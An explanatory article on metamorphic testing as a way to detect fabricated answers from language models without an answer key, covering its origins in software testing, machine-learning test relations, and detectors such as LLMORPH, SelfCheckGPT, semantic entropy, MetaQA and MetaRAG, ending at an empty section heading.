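# Metamorphic testing for fabrication in language models

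## Fabrication, missing answer keys and metamorphic relations

Metamorphic testing is a method for finding errors in software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related in the way a correct program's outputs would have to be. The method dates from 1998 and was developed for ordinary software such as compilers and numerical routines. Researchers now also use it to look for fabrication and other errors in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word.

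### What counts as a fabrication

A fabrication is a specific claim that a model presents as fact without support in the supplied material or in reliable knowledge. Examples include an invented court case and a wrong date stated without qualification. "I'm not sure, but possibly 1962" isn't a fabrication, because it warns the reader. The annotators of *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, used a similar distinction. They counted unsupported real-world facts as hallucinations, treated other incorrect outputs as plain errors, and let cautious answers pass.

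The literature usually calls fabrication "hallucination", but it also uses that word for other things. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from openly expressed uncertainty, and 4 said their own paper had done so. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which about 40% of researchers preferred the term "fabrication".

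"Confabulation" is the more confusing word, because two of its technical meanings nearly contradict each other. In clinical medicine, where the term comes from, it describes patients who fill gaps in memory with false accounts without intending to deceive anyone. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts off a program's random choices). For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Kim and colleagues would call that a "semantic illusion", and they use "confabulation" for an error that no rewording, instruction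 or sampling setting corrects. Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford co-wrote both papers. Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025), in *ReFACT*, use the word for fluent, plausible scientific text that is false, whether or not the answer is stable, such as a statement that mitochondria produce glucose through cellular respiration.

A tester who rewords a question and checks whether the answer changes has a fair chance of catching the sotorasib error, but cannot catch an answer that stays wrong in the same way under every wording.

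The phrase "without support" also covers two separate standards. Factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with the context, meaning the documents, tool results or other material the model receives along with the question. Wang and colleagues count a model as unfaithful if it produces content that the input does not directly support, even when the content is true. An answer can therefore meet either standard and fail the other. For example, if a travel brochure in the context misprints the opening year of the Eiffel Tower as 1899 instead of 1889, the answer "1899" is faithful but not factual, and "1889" is factual but not faithful. Neither answer is a fabrication, since each has support somewhere, but "1920" would be one because neither the brochure nor the world supports it.

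Some surveys use "fabrication" more narrowly. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) divides factuality errors into contradictions of known facts and "factual fabrications", which are inventions of things that don't exist or that no available source could verify. The wider sense covers both, and it suits testing better because a tester with no answer key usually can't tell a distorted fact from an invented one.

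### The oracle problem

To check factuality directly, a tester needs a way to determine whether an output is correct. Software engineers call this a test oracle, and it can be an answer key, a trusted older program or an expert. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) describe the oracle problem as arising when an oracle does not exist or would take too many resources to use. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. To confirm its answer by brute force, the tester would have to list every possible path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the network.

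Language models have a severe form of this problem, partly because most questions have many acceptable answers. One question in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments was about the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service. The answer key had "1998" and the model answered "1 October 1998", which a word-for-word comparison would mark wrong. Their own method, which groups answers by meaning, also failed here. It put answers with a full date and those with only a year into different groups, and so wrongly flagged a probable confabulation. For a summary or a page of advice, nobody could write out all the acceptable answers in advance.

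Labelling also takes a lot of work. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that failures can be rare and depend on small changes in phrasing, so confidence in a system may require tests on millions of inputs. To build the ReFACT benchmark, Wang and colleagues had a model insert subtle errors into scientific answers, then had three people review every item. Any two reviewers agreed about 73% of the time on whether an item was usable, and only 58% of the last batch of 400 items were usable. The finished benchmark has 1,001 question-answer pairs, a respectable size for a benchmark but far short of the millions of inputs Terragni describes.

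A published answer key can also leak. If a benchmark is on the public internet, its questions and answers may end up in the next model's training data, and a correct answer then shows only that the model has seen the key. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, lists data leakage among the field's critical bottlenecks. Freshly editing a question helps somewhat, because the edited version is unlikely to be in the training data, although the original may well be.

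The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs. Zheng and colleagues note that hardware and implementation details can cause this even under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token (a word or word-piece). When Kim and colleagues varied the decoding settings of Llama models, the responses matched word for word only 34% of the time, yet the labels they assigned agreed 85% of the time. Much of the variation was evidently in wording, so a tester who compares raw text will find many differences even when the answers agree. Running each question only once won't show how typical the answer was.

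### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation replaces the missing answer key with a fact about how answers hang together. The formal definition, from Chen and colleagues, runs as follows. Let f be the function that the program is supposed to compute, X the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs. A metamorphic relation is a necessary property of f over a sequence of n inputs, with n at least 2, and their outputs. It can be written as a set

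R ⊆ Xⁿ × Yⁿ

Each member of R is a list of n inputs and n outputs that together have the required property, where n is at least 2. The correct function f always satisfies the relation, so the tester replaces f with the actual program, P, and checks whether P satisfies it too. The rule that sin x always lies between −1 and 1 is not a metamorphic relation because it concerns only one run at a time, although a program that breaks it is faulty.

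The sine function is the standard illustration, and Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016) use it to open *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*. Every angle satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x. Written as a set, the relation is

R = {(x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂) : if x₂ = π − x₁, then y₁ = y₂}

Suppose a programmer computes the sine from its series, x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − …, and carelessly stops after three terms. The test has four steps.

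1. Source input. The tester picks x₁ = 1.234, without knowing its sine.
2. Transformation. The relation supplies a follow-up input, x₂ = π − 1.234, or about 1.9076.
3. Execution. The program runs on both inputs and returns 0.9447 for the first and 0.9612 for the second.
4. Check. The outputs should be equal, give or take rounding error. They differ by more than 0.016, which is a violation, so the program has a fault.

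Nobody had to look up the sine of 1.234. (It is 0.9438, so both outputs were wrong.) The same relation works for any other angle, and a computer can generate as many pairs as the tester wants. According to Terragni, the main economic advantage is that someone writes the relation once and it then serves as the oracle for an unlimited number of tests.

In many relations, a condition on the inputs implies a condition on the outputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) write this as Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. For example, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, then f(x₁) = f(x₂). Chen and colleagues stress that not all relations have this form. If the shortest path from a to b passes through c, then the shortest paths from a to c and from c to b must add up to the same length. The tester can't choose c before seeing the program's first answer,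 so the follow-up inputs depend on an output. The same is true of tests that reword a model's own answer.

### Invariance and directional relations

An invariance relation requires the answer to stay the same when the input is changed, while a directional relation requires the answer to change in a stated way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) built tests of both kinds into CheckList, a toolkit for testing language software. They tried these tests on commercial sentiment analysers, which rate a text as positive, negative or neutral.

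To test invariance, they swapped one place name for another in tweets addressed to airlines, such as Cuba for Canada, which should not change the sentiment. Google's analyser changed its classification in 20.8% of these tests. To test direction, they added an insult such as "You are lame." to the end of a tweet, which should not make the sentiment more positive. They counted a failure only when the score rose by more than 0.1, and Google's analyser failed 34.6% of the time. These systems date from 2019, so the figures don't describe current models. The test design still applies, and it lets a tester find failures without knowing whether the original tweet was positive or negative.

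Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations for language tasks from 44 papers and found that most required equivalent outputs. The next most common type required only that the outputs differ. This mix is not ideal for detecting fabrication, because a model that gives the same invented birthday twice satisfies an invariance relation. A directional relation can catch the fabrication if the tester can think of an edit that makes the old answer unacceptable.

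### What a violation proves

The relation is "necessary" in the sense that it holds whenever P computes f correctly. So if the relation fails, P must be wrong on at least one of the n inputs, but the violation doesn't reveal which. In the sine example both outputs were wrong, but Cho and colleagues report a case in which only one was. They asked GPT-4 whether a hypothesis followed from a premise, and it answered "neutral", meaning that the premise didn't settle the question either way. After a paraphrase, it answered "entailment", meaning that the hypothesis did follow. The first answer was right, because nothing in the premise showed that the man it described was performing, and he might have been playing at home. The test could find the faulty pair automatically, but somebody had to read the pair to tell which answer was wrong.

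A program can satisfy a true relation and still be wrong, so a pass proves much less than a violation. The careless three-term sine program satisfies another true relation, sin(−x) = −sin x, at every angle, because each term of the series changes sign with x. A programmer on a Fortran discussion forum, in the thread *About "Metamorphic Testing" (property based tests)*, points out that even a routine that always returns 0 satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x. Checking more relations makes a pass stronger evidence of correctness, but Chen and colleagues warn that even a complete set of relations might not amount to an oracle.

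In language tasks, the relation itself may not hold, unlike the sine identity, which is a theorem. Zheng and colleagues offer as a reasonable relation that changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not change the sentiment label. This works when the only labels are positive, neutral and negative. It would be false on a five-star scale, where a model could correctly move from four stars to five. Randomness is another difficulty, since two runs on the same input may disagree. A tester can run each input several times and compare how often each answer comes up.

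Suppose a tester gives a model a short text about an invented chemist, Marta Kolb. One sentence says she was born in Linz, and another mentions that she studied in Graz. The tester asks where she was born, and the model answers "Linz". The tester then deletes the birthplace sentence and asks again, with an instruction to answer only from the text. The relation is directional because the answer should change from "Linz" to saying that the text doesn't give her birthplace. If the model answers "Graz", it has fabricated a birthplace, and the tester can see this without outside records of birthplaces. A real chemist would make the result harder to interpret, because the model might answer "Linz" again from memory, which would be true but no longer supported by the text.

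## Metamorphic relations in software testing and machine learning

### The 1998 report

Chen and colleagues introduced metamorphic testing in a 1998 technical report from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, partly to address the missing answer key. They also thought testers were wasting information, because they looked closely at tests that exposed errors but seldom did anything more with tests that passed. They proposed assuming that the program was still faulty after a passed test, thinking of the mistakes programmers usually make in that kind of program, and building the next test from the last one to expose such a mistake.

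The first example is binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the number, and repeating. The list is 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, and the program has to find 25. It looks at 15, moves to the upper half, finds 25 and correctly returns position 6. Searching for the neighbours of 25, which are 18 and 40, should then return positions 5 and 7, but the program finds neither. The programmer wrote mid+2 instead of mid+1, so when the program moves to the upper half, it skips the entry right after the middle one.

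An oracle was available here, because anyone can look at the sixth entry. One was also available for their program for solving simultaneous equations. The program solved a set of three equations correctly, which substituting the solution back into the equations would have confirmed. When they swapped the second and third equations, which can't affect the solution, the program reported that there was none. They could again identify the faulty line, where the programmer had failed to reset a variable. Their example of a program with no practical oracle was one for the shortest-path problem, and they considered using metamorphic testing on such programs particularly interesting.

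They also intended the method for live systems, where nobody normally checks the output, so they required each extra test to take less time to construct and check than the program takes to run, and forbade tests that altered the live database. Terragni names Meta, NASA and Google among the organisations that have since used metamorphic testing. Google used it to test compilers, which are conventional software.

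### Classifiers, driving, translation and question answering

Between 2010 and 2021, researchers extended metamorphic testing to machine learning. The results below describe the systems of that period, but researchers later reused many of the relations to test language models.

Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010), in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, tested classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new items into classes. One was the k-nearest-neighbours program in Weka, a machine learning toolkit. It measures the distance from a new item to every training example and takes a vote among the k closest. The distance between a training example s and a new item a, each with m attributes, is

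√[(s₁ − a₁)² + … + (sₘ − aₘ)²]

The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so the prediction should stay the same if the tester reorders the attributes in the same way throughout the data. Xie and colleagues used relations like this one to find defects in Weka. They also concluded that a good cross-validation score, which measures accuracy on held-back parts of the data, isn't enough to show that a classifier's code is correct.

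A correct program can violate some of their relations. Under one of them, removing all the training examples of a class that the program did not predict should leave the prediction unchanged. But suppose k is 7 and the nearest examples vote three for class A, two for B and two for C, so the program predicts A. If the tester removes class B, the two next-nearest examples take the place of the B examples, and if both belong to C, then C wins by four votes to three. Xie and colleagues therefore separated necessary properties, whose violation proves a defect, from properties that users merely expect, whose violation does not necessarily indicate one.

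Nearly all the relations in the later work are merely expected to hold. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three neural networks that had done well in a self-driving competition run by Udacity. Each network turned a camera image into a steering angle. The relation was that rain, fog, blur or a change of lighting should not alter the angle much. Tian and colleagues edited real images in nine such ways and found thousands of violations, many of which they thought could lead to fatal crashes. The tester has to decide how large a change in angle to allow, because a tight tolerance flags harmless steering adjustments and a loose one misses dangerous ones.

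*DeepRoad* (2018), another paper on testing self-driving software, uses one formula for mathematical functions and steering networks alike. In slightly simplified notation, it is

P(a(x)) = b(P(x)) for every input x

where P is the program, a is a change to the input and b is a change to the output. For the rule sin(−x) = −sin x, both a and b reverse the sign. For driving, a might add rain to the picture, and b would leave the steering angle alone. The formula is the same, but the first relation follows from the definition of the sine and the second rests on an opinion about good driving.

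He, Meister and Su (2020) tested machine translation using the relation that replacing one noun or adjective in a sentence with another that fits should leave the grammatical structure of the translation much the same. According to a table of earlier results compiled by Cho and colleagues, 22% to 30% of the problems reported with this relation were false alarms. Across the eight translation studies in the table, the range was 0% to 57%.

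In *Testing Your Question Answering Software via Asking Recursively*, S. Chen, Jin and Xie (2021) tested question-answering software by using the program's answer to make the next question. For example, if a program answers "Jane Austen" when asked who wrote *Emma*, it should answer "yes" when asked if Jane Austen wrote *Emma*. In the same table, their false alarms range from 0% to 19%. Several fabrication detectors now similarly start from the model's own answer.

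### Expectations instead of theorems

Cho and colleagues found that a relation in language tasks is more of a guideline than a rule like x² = (−x)², for which a false alarm could only mean that somebody had written the relation down wrongly. One relation they collected requires the output to differ after the tester replaces keywords with unrelated terms. Somebody still has to decide which words are keywords, which terms are unrelated, and how different the outputs must be. Zheng and colleagues describe the resulting tension between missing failures when a relation is too weak and raising false alarms when it is too strong.

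A violation is also harder to act on in machine learning. In the binary search example it led to a wrong line of code, but the code that runs a neural network can be correct while the network steers a car off the road, because the network's behaviour comes from numbers set during training. Terragni notes that the cause may lie in billions of parameters, trained on data the tester has never seen. Tian and colleagues retrained their networks on the edited images, which made them more robust. The maker of a product based on a language model can change the instructions, filter the outputs or fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples). None of these is a repair like changing mid+2 to mid+1, because nobody can confirm that the fault is gone by inspecting the altered system. Terragni suggests running the same relations after every change of model or instructions and watching for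 a rise in the failure rate. This makes sense even if some violations are false alarms, provided that their share stays roughly constant.

### The LLMORPH study

Cho and colleagues carried out the broadest study of the method on language models up to 2025. They searched for papers up to June 2024, reviewed 1,024 and kept 44 that tested language software and stated their relations explicitly. All 44 dated from 2018 or later. From these they collected the 191 relations mentioned earlier, which covered 24 language tasks, and built 36 of them into a testing tool called LLMORPH.

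They tried the tool on four tasks: answering a question from a passage, deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. For each task they drew 1,000 items from a public dataset. They ran about 560,000 tests in total on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all now several generations old.

Ordinary code made the simple edits, such as typing errors and extra spaces. Hermes 2 wrote the paraphrases and other complex edits, even though it was also one of the models under test. The tool compared answers exactly when they came from a few fixed labels, and used a small language model to score the similarity of free-text answers. Answers that should be equivalent had to score above 0.8, and answers that should differ had to score below 0.4. Cho and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand on trial data to keep 75% of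 the genuine violations, accepting the loss of the rest in order to have fewer false alarms.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *LLMORPH*, a shorter paper about the tool itself, give an example with GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4.

1. Source input. The passage reads "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque." The question, which is missing a verb, is "What geological features formed by glaciers?" The instructions tell the model to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it can't answer.
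2. Transformation. The tool adds random spaces to the text, which should not change the answer.
3. Execution. The model answers "unknown" to the original and "cirque" to the version with extra spaces.
4. Check. The answers differ, so the tool reports a violation.

Cho and colleagues say that "unknown" is the correct answer, because a cirque forms glaciers and not the other way round. The answer is correct, but their reason is wrong, since glaciers do carve out cirques. "Unknown" is correct because the instructions limited the model to the passage, which only says that glaciers form in cirques. "Cirque" is unfaithful to the passage but true, and it isn't a fabrication because reliable knowledge supports it. The violation is still real, because a few spaces changed whether the model followed its instructions.

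On average, 18% of the tests found a violation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3 and 21% for Hermes 2. Rates varied far more between metamorphic relations than between models, from about 0% to 80%. The relation with the 80% rate swaps two people or things. For example, if the model says that Anna is Ben's mother, then asking about Ben and Anna in the reverse order should produce the opposite relationship. Two of the relations that models almost never violated required only that the answer not be "contradiction", which is easy to satisfy.

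These violation rates include false alarms. The researchers inspected more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults and the rest false alarms. The tool paper reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Rates were highest on tasks with free-form answers, and the most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the text too much or too little. The sample took about three violations from every combination of model, task and relation, so rare kinds of violation counted as much as common ones. The share of real faults among all the violations could therefore be higher or lower than 62%.

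The datasets came with answer keys, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether the model answered each source input correctly. Across all tests, the two checks compare as follows (shares are rounded).

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The original answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, but the relation was violated in only roughly a quarter of those, or 10% of all tests. In the rest, the model's two answers satisfied the relation even though the first was wrong, often because the second was wrong in a similar way. This is the study's most discouraging result for anyone hoping to replace an answer key with metamorphic relations.

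Cho and colleagues put more weight on the 11% of tests in which the original answer was right but the relation was still violated. They count these as faults that labelled testing misses. This is reasonable, because the model probably went wrong on the edited input, which had no answer key. But judging by the hand inspection, a good part of the 11% may be false alarms. The answer key wasn't fully reliable either. In the relation-naming task, it marked the original answer wrong in 87% of tests, and Cho and colleagues suspect that the comparison rejected valid alternatives. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

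They also reran all 99,099 failing tests nine times to check whether the violations were random. Most were repeatable. Counting the first run, 62% failed at least six times out of ten, and 28% failed every time. Repetition was a poor way to weed out false alarms, because a bad edit, such as a misspelling that destroys a question's meaning, is present in every run. Of the false alarms caused by bad edits, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults.

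### Repeated tries and close variants in late 2026

The best language models still give inconsistent answers to simple questions, though models have improved a great deal since GPT-4. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 short problems, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The problems are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of an image. People working alone solved 91% of the originals, typically in about a minute.

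This design measures how often a model still succeeds when a prompt is repeated or slightly edited, which an invariance test depends on. It isn't metamorphic testing in the strict sense, because a variant may have a different answer from the original and a judge (a language model used as a grader) marked every response against a reference answer.

Kelly and colleagues ran each problem six times. From the number of correct runs, c, they calculated the chance that four runs drawn at random from the six would all be correct:

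[c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3)] / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)

They multiplied the results for the four problems in a family to get the chance that all 16 tries would succeed. This measure penalizes occasional errors heavily. If a model gets three of the problems right every time and the fourth right in five runs out of six, its ordinary accuracy on the family is 23 out of 24, or 96%, but its consistency score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%.

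The five most consistent models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2, in ninth place, fell from 93.4% on a single try to 73.7%. Much of the drop occurs because even rare errors add up over 16 tries. The researchers also selected for difficulty by keeping only problems that at least one earlier model had failed. Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On the text-only families, the top nine models scored 83% to 97% for consistency.

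The distribution of failures is more useful to a tester than the scores. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from problems that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest from problems it got wrong only sometimes. Repeating a question can expose the occasional errors but not the constant ones. Close variants could expose many of the constant errors too. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four problems, and the model solved the other three every time. If there were a sound rule for how the four answers should be related, a tester without an answer key would see that one answer was inconsistent with the other three.

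## Rewording and negating the model's own answer

A tester can also keep the question the same and reword or negate the model's answer, then ask the model whether each version is true. If the original answer was right, the model should accept the rewordings and reject the negations. These methods grew out of a simpler one, asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree.

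### Asking the same question again

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two unfinished sentences to explain why facts a model has learned should recur from one run to the next and invented ones should not. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about Messi gives "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", many continuations are about equally likely, so the model samples one more or less at random and will probably produce a different one on the next run.

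SelfCheckGPT compares one main response, generated with the randomness setting (the temperature) at 0, with 20 more responses to the same prompt at a temperature of 1. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing them, including a classifier trained to spot contradictions and a count of how often the same words recur. In the easiest to describe, they prompt a language model with a sentence from the main response and one of the samples, and ask whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" scores 0, "No" scores 1, and anything else scores 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over the samples, and a higher score means the sentence is more suspicious. A sentence that 14 samples support and 6 don't scores 6/20, or 0.3.

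Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, after labelling all 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% of the sentences contained errors. The probabilities GPT-3 had assigned to its own words were a fair guide to which sentences were wrong, but the team reports that SelfCheckGPT was considerably better. It also works on models whose makers don't reveal those probabilities. Researchers still use it as a point of comparison, for example in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026).

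Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, also samples several answers. It groups those that mean the same thing and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. In its simplest form, if p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the answers in each group, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose ten answers about the target of sotorasib split six to four between KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D. Then H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. H would be ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten answers differed in meaning, and 0 if they all meant the same thing.

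A model that repeats the same error defeats both methods. If all ten answers are wrongly KRAS G12D, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten were right. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude cases in which a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception or because its reasoning fails systematically. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* is less careful. It recommends semantic entropy as a safety check for medical use because an answer is more trustworthy when the samples agree. That is true on average, but a model that consistently repeats a widespread medical myth would pass this check.

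### MetaQA

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the problem. ChatGPT answered a legal question wrongly and repeated the error in most of the fresh samples, so SelfCheckGPT gave the answer a reassuring score of 0.1. The paper's own method, MetaQA, gave it 1.0, the worst possible score. The model under test carries out all four of MetaQA's steps.

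1. Short answer. The model answers in a brief but complete sentence, such as "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan."
2. Versions. The model writes several rewordings ("The sport with the highest popularity in Japan is baseball") and several negations ("The most popular sport in Japan is not baseball").
3. Verdicts. The model judges each version in a separate query and replies "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure".
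4. Score. Each verdict earns points for suspicion, and the average is the answer's score. MetaQA flags the answer if the score is at least 0.5.

The instructions for the second step require a negation to contradict the original sentence directly, not merely make a different statement. A sentence and its direct negation can't both be false, so a model that rejects both has contradicted itself. "Sumo is the most popular sport in Japan" is not a direct negation of "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan", because a model could reject both without contradiction.

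The points are as follows.

| Verdict | Reworded version | Negated version |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 1 |
| No | 1 | 0 |
| Not Sure | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The preprint's formula for negated versions has a misprint. It lists "Not Sure" twice, once with 0 points and once with 0.5, and omits "No". The surrounding text shows that "No" is the expected verdict when a right answer is negated, so "No" should get the 0 points.

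One of the worked examples concerns a popular myth. Asked what percentage of the brain a human typically uses, a model answered "about 10%". It gave much the same answer in most of the fresh samples, and SelfCheckGPT's score was only 0.2. MetaQA's ten versions went like this:

- The model rejected four rewordings, for 4 points.
- It accepted three negations, such as "Humans typically use more than 10% of their brains", for 3 points.
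- It was unsure about a fourth negation, for 0.5 points.
- It rejected a fifth negation, for 0 points.

Yang and colleagues print only these nine verdicts, which add up to 7.5 points. Their published score is 0.75, or 7.5/10, which fits a tenth version that scored zero, such as a rewording that the model accepted. MetaQA flags the answer at that score.

The fifth negation, "90% of their brains are typically unused by humans", actually restates the myth. The model was right to reject it, but because MetaQA had classed it as a negation, the rejection counted as support for the myth. If it had been classed as a rewording, the rejection would have added a point and raised the score to 0.85. The error didn't change the outcome here, but Yang and colleagues found that such double negatives recurred, and one could change the outcome when a score is near the threshold.

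With equal numbers of rewordings and negations, a model that says "Yes" to everything averages exactly 0.5, because the rewordings score 0 and the negations score 1. The average is the same if it answers "No" or "Not Sure" to everything. MetaQA flags all three patterns, even when the original answer was right. This is defensible, since such verdicts carry no information about the answer, but it means some flags come from poor judging rather than a wrong answer.

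#### Results

Yang and colleagues used 1,582 questions from three datasets. TruthfulQA supplied 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and HotpotQA supplied 610 that need facts from more than one place. The remaining 155 came from FreshQA, which includes questions about changing facts and questions with false premises. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B all of the questions. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the figures are useful for comparing the methods but not for judging current systems. The researchers used the answer keys only to measure how well the detectors did, and they had to update 238 entries in TruthfulQA, many because the key omitted correct answers.

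Precision is the share of flagged answers that were really wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the method flagged. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). These are the averages over the three datasets for GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQA | 0.699 | 0.504 | 0.584 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.625 | 0.306 | 0.403 |

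MetaQA had a higher average F1 score than SelfCheckGPT with every model, by 0.154 to 0.368. With Mistral 7B it scored 0.435 against 0.205. The choice of threshold explains part of the lead. SelfCheckGPT's scores tend to be low, as in the brain example, where a threshold of 0.2 would have let it catch the error too. When Yang and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.2 to 0.7, MetaQA's advantage in F1 ranged from 16% to 80%. MetaQA also cost slightly less to run than SelfCheckGPT, but with GPT-4o it used about 15 times as many tokens as simply answering the question.

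A recall of 0.504 means that about half of the wrong answers passed. On TruthfulQA, the published rates imply roughly 148 wrong answers from GPT-4o, of which MetaQA flagged 68 and missed 80. It also flagged 24 right answers. Overall, 18% of the answers were wrong, compared with 74% of those MetaQA flagged and 11% of those it passed. Of the answers SelfCheckGPT passed, 15% were wrong. MetaQA's flags would therefore be much more useful for choosing which answers to check by hand than for deciding which to publish unchecked.

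### DrHall

Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) also try to get a model to change a wrong answer, but their framework, DrHall, varies how the model reaches the answer as well as the answer itself. Zheng and colleagues count six basic relations and three composite ones. Some act on the question, for example by having the model reason step by step, answer in several languages, or use extra information from an outside source. Others act on the answer, like those in MetaQA. One of these repeats the model's answer and adds, "Is this statement not true?"

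DrHall is based on the idea that a model should be able to reach a well-learned fact by many routes, while a fabricated answer depends on the route that produced it. When the results disagree, DrHall takes a vote among them and can replace the original answer with the winner.

The vote goes beyond SelfCheckGPT and MetaQA, which only flag possible fabrications. It works when the model answers one prompt wrongly but most of the others correctly. If most prompts elicit the same myth, the vote confirms it and could even overturn a correct answer. Outside information might correct this, but the test would then no longer rely on the model alone.

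### Checking single claims against documents

Many companies connect a chatbot to their own documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches for passages related to the user's question and gives them to the model as context. In *MetaRAG*, Sok, Luz and Haddam adapted MetaQA to such systems at the car-parts company Forvia. Unlike MetaQA, their method splits a long answer into single claims before testing it, and the judge compares each version with the retrieved passages instead of relying on its own memory.

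One of their illustrations is a chatbot that says ibuprofen is safe throughout pregnancy, although the retrieved passage warns against it in the third trimester. MetaRAG would isolate the claim and produce rewordings such as "Pregnant women can take ibuprofen safely at any stage" and negations such as "Ibuprofen is not safe throughout pregnancy". The passage contradicts the first and supports the second, so both earn a full point. With N versions of each kind, the score of claim i is the average over all of them:

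Sᵢ = (points for the N rewordings + points for the N negations) / 2N

The score of the whole answer is the highest Sᵢ, because one dangerous sentence can make an otherwise accurate answer harmful, and an average would dilute that sentence's score. The maximum also shows which claim to check. Its drawback is that a single mistaken verdict pattern can flag a long answer even if the rest is sound.

MetaRAG uses the same points as MetaQA, which causes a problem for claims that the documents never mention. "Not sure" is then the correct verdict on every rewording and every negation, so the claim scores exactly 0.5. Sok and colleagues give an example in which a chatbot asserts that refugees automatically receive a certain protection and the retrieved legal text doesn't settle the matter. They flag answers that score above the threshold of 0.5 in one place and answers that score at least 0.5 in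 another. Only the second rule would catch an invented claim that scores exactly 0.5. Giving a full point for "Not sure" on a rewording would be safer, since the relation requires the documents to support the rewording and they don't.

The researchers tested 26 configurations of MetaRAG on 67 chatbot answers based on 23 internal documents. Human annotators had judged 31 of the answers to contain hallucinations. The configurations differed in the number of versions per claim (two or five of each kind), the temperature, and the models used to split the answers, write the versions and judge them. Most configurations used GPT-4.1 or its smaller variant, and some used a panel of four models as the judge.

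The best F1 was 0.939, far above anything MetaQA achieved, but the judge had an easier job because the relevant passages were in front of it. The three leading configurations each made four mistakes on the 67 answers:

| Setup | False alarms | Missed hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of judges, two versions of each kind | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge, five of each, temperature 0.7 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge, five of each, temperature 0 | 2 | 2 |

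With only 67 answers, the ranking is unreliable. When Sok and colleagues reran the top configurations with five different random seeds, the F1 of the original leader fell to 0.911, and the configuration that had been fourth came first with 0.940. They also chose the top configurations using the same answers on which they reported results, which tends to inflate the top score.

A more important gap is that every configuration used both rewordings and negations, so the experiments don't show whether either improves on asking a judge once whether the passages support the original claim. They may well help, because using several wordings averages out the judge's occasional errors. But MetaRAG's detection depends mostly on the documents and doesn't require the model's answers to be inconsistent. A model that consistently repeats a myth still fails the test if the documents contradict it.

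### Cross-questioning a model about its code repairs

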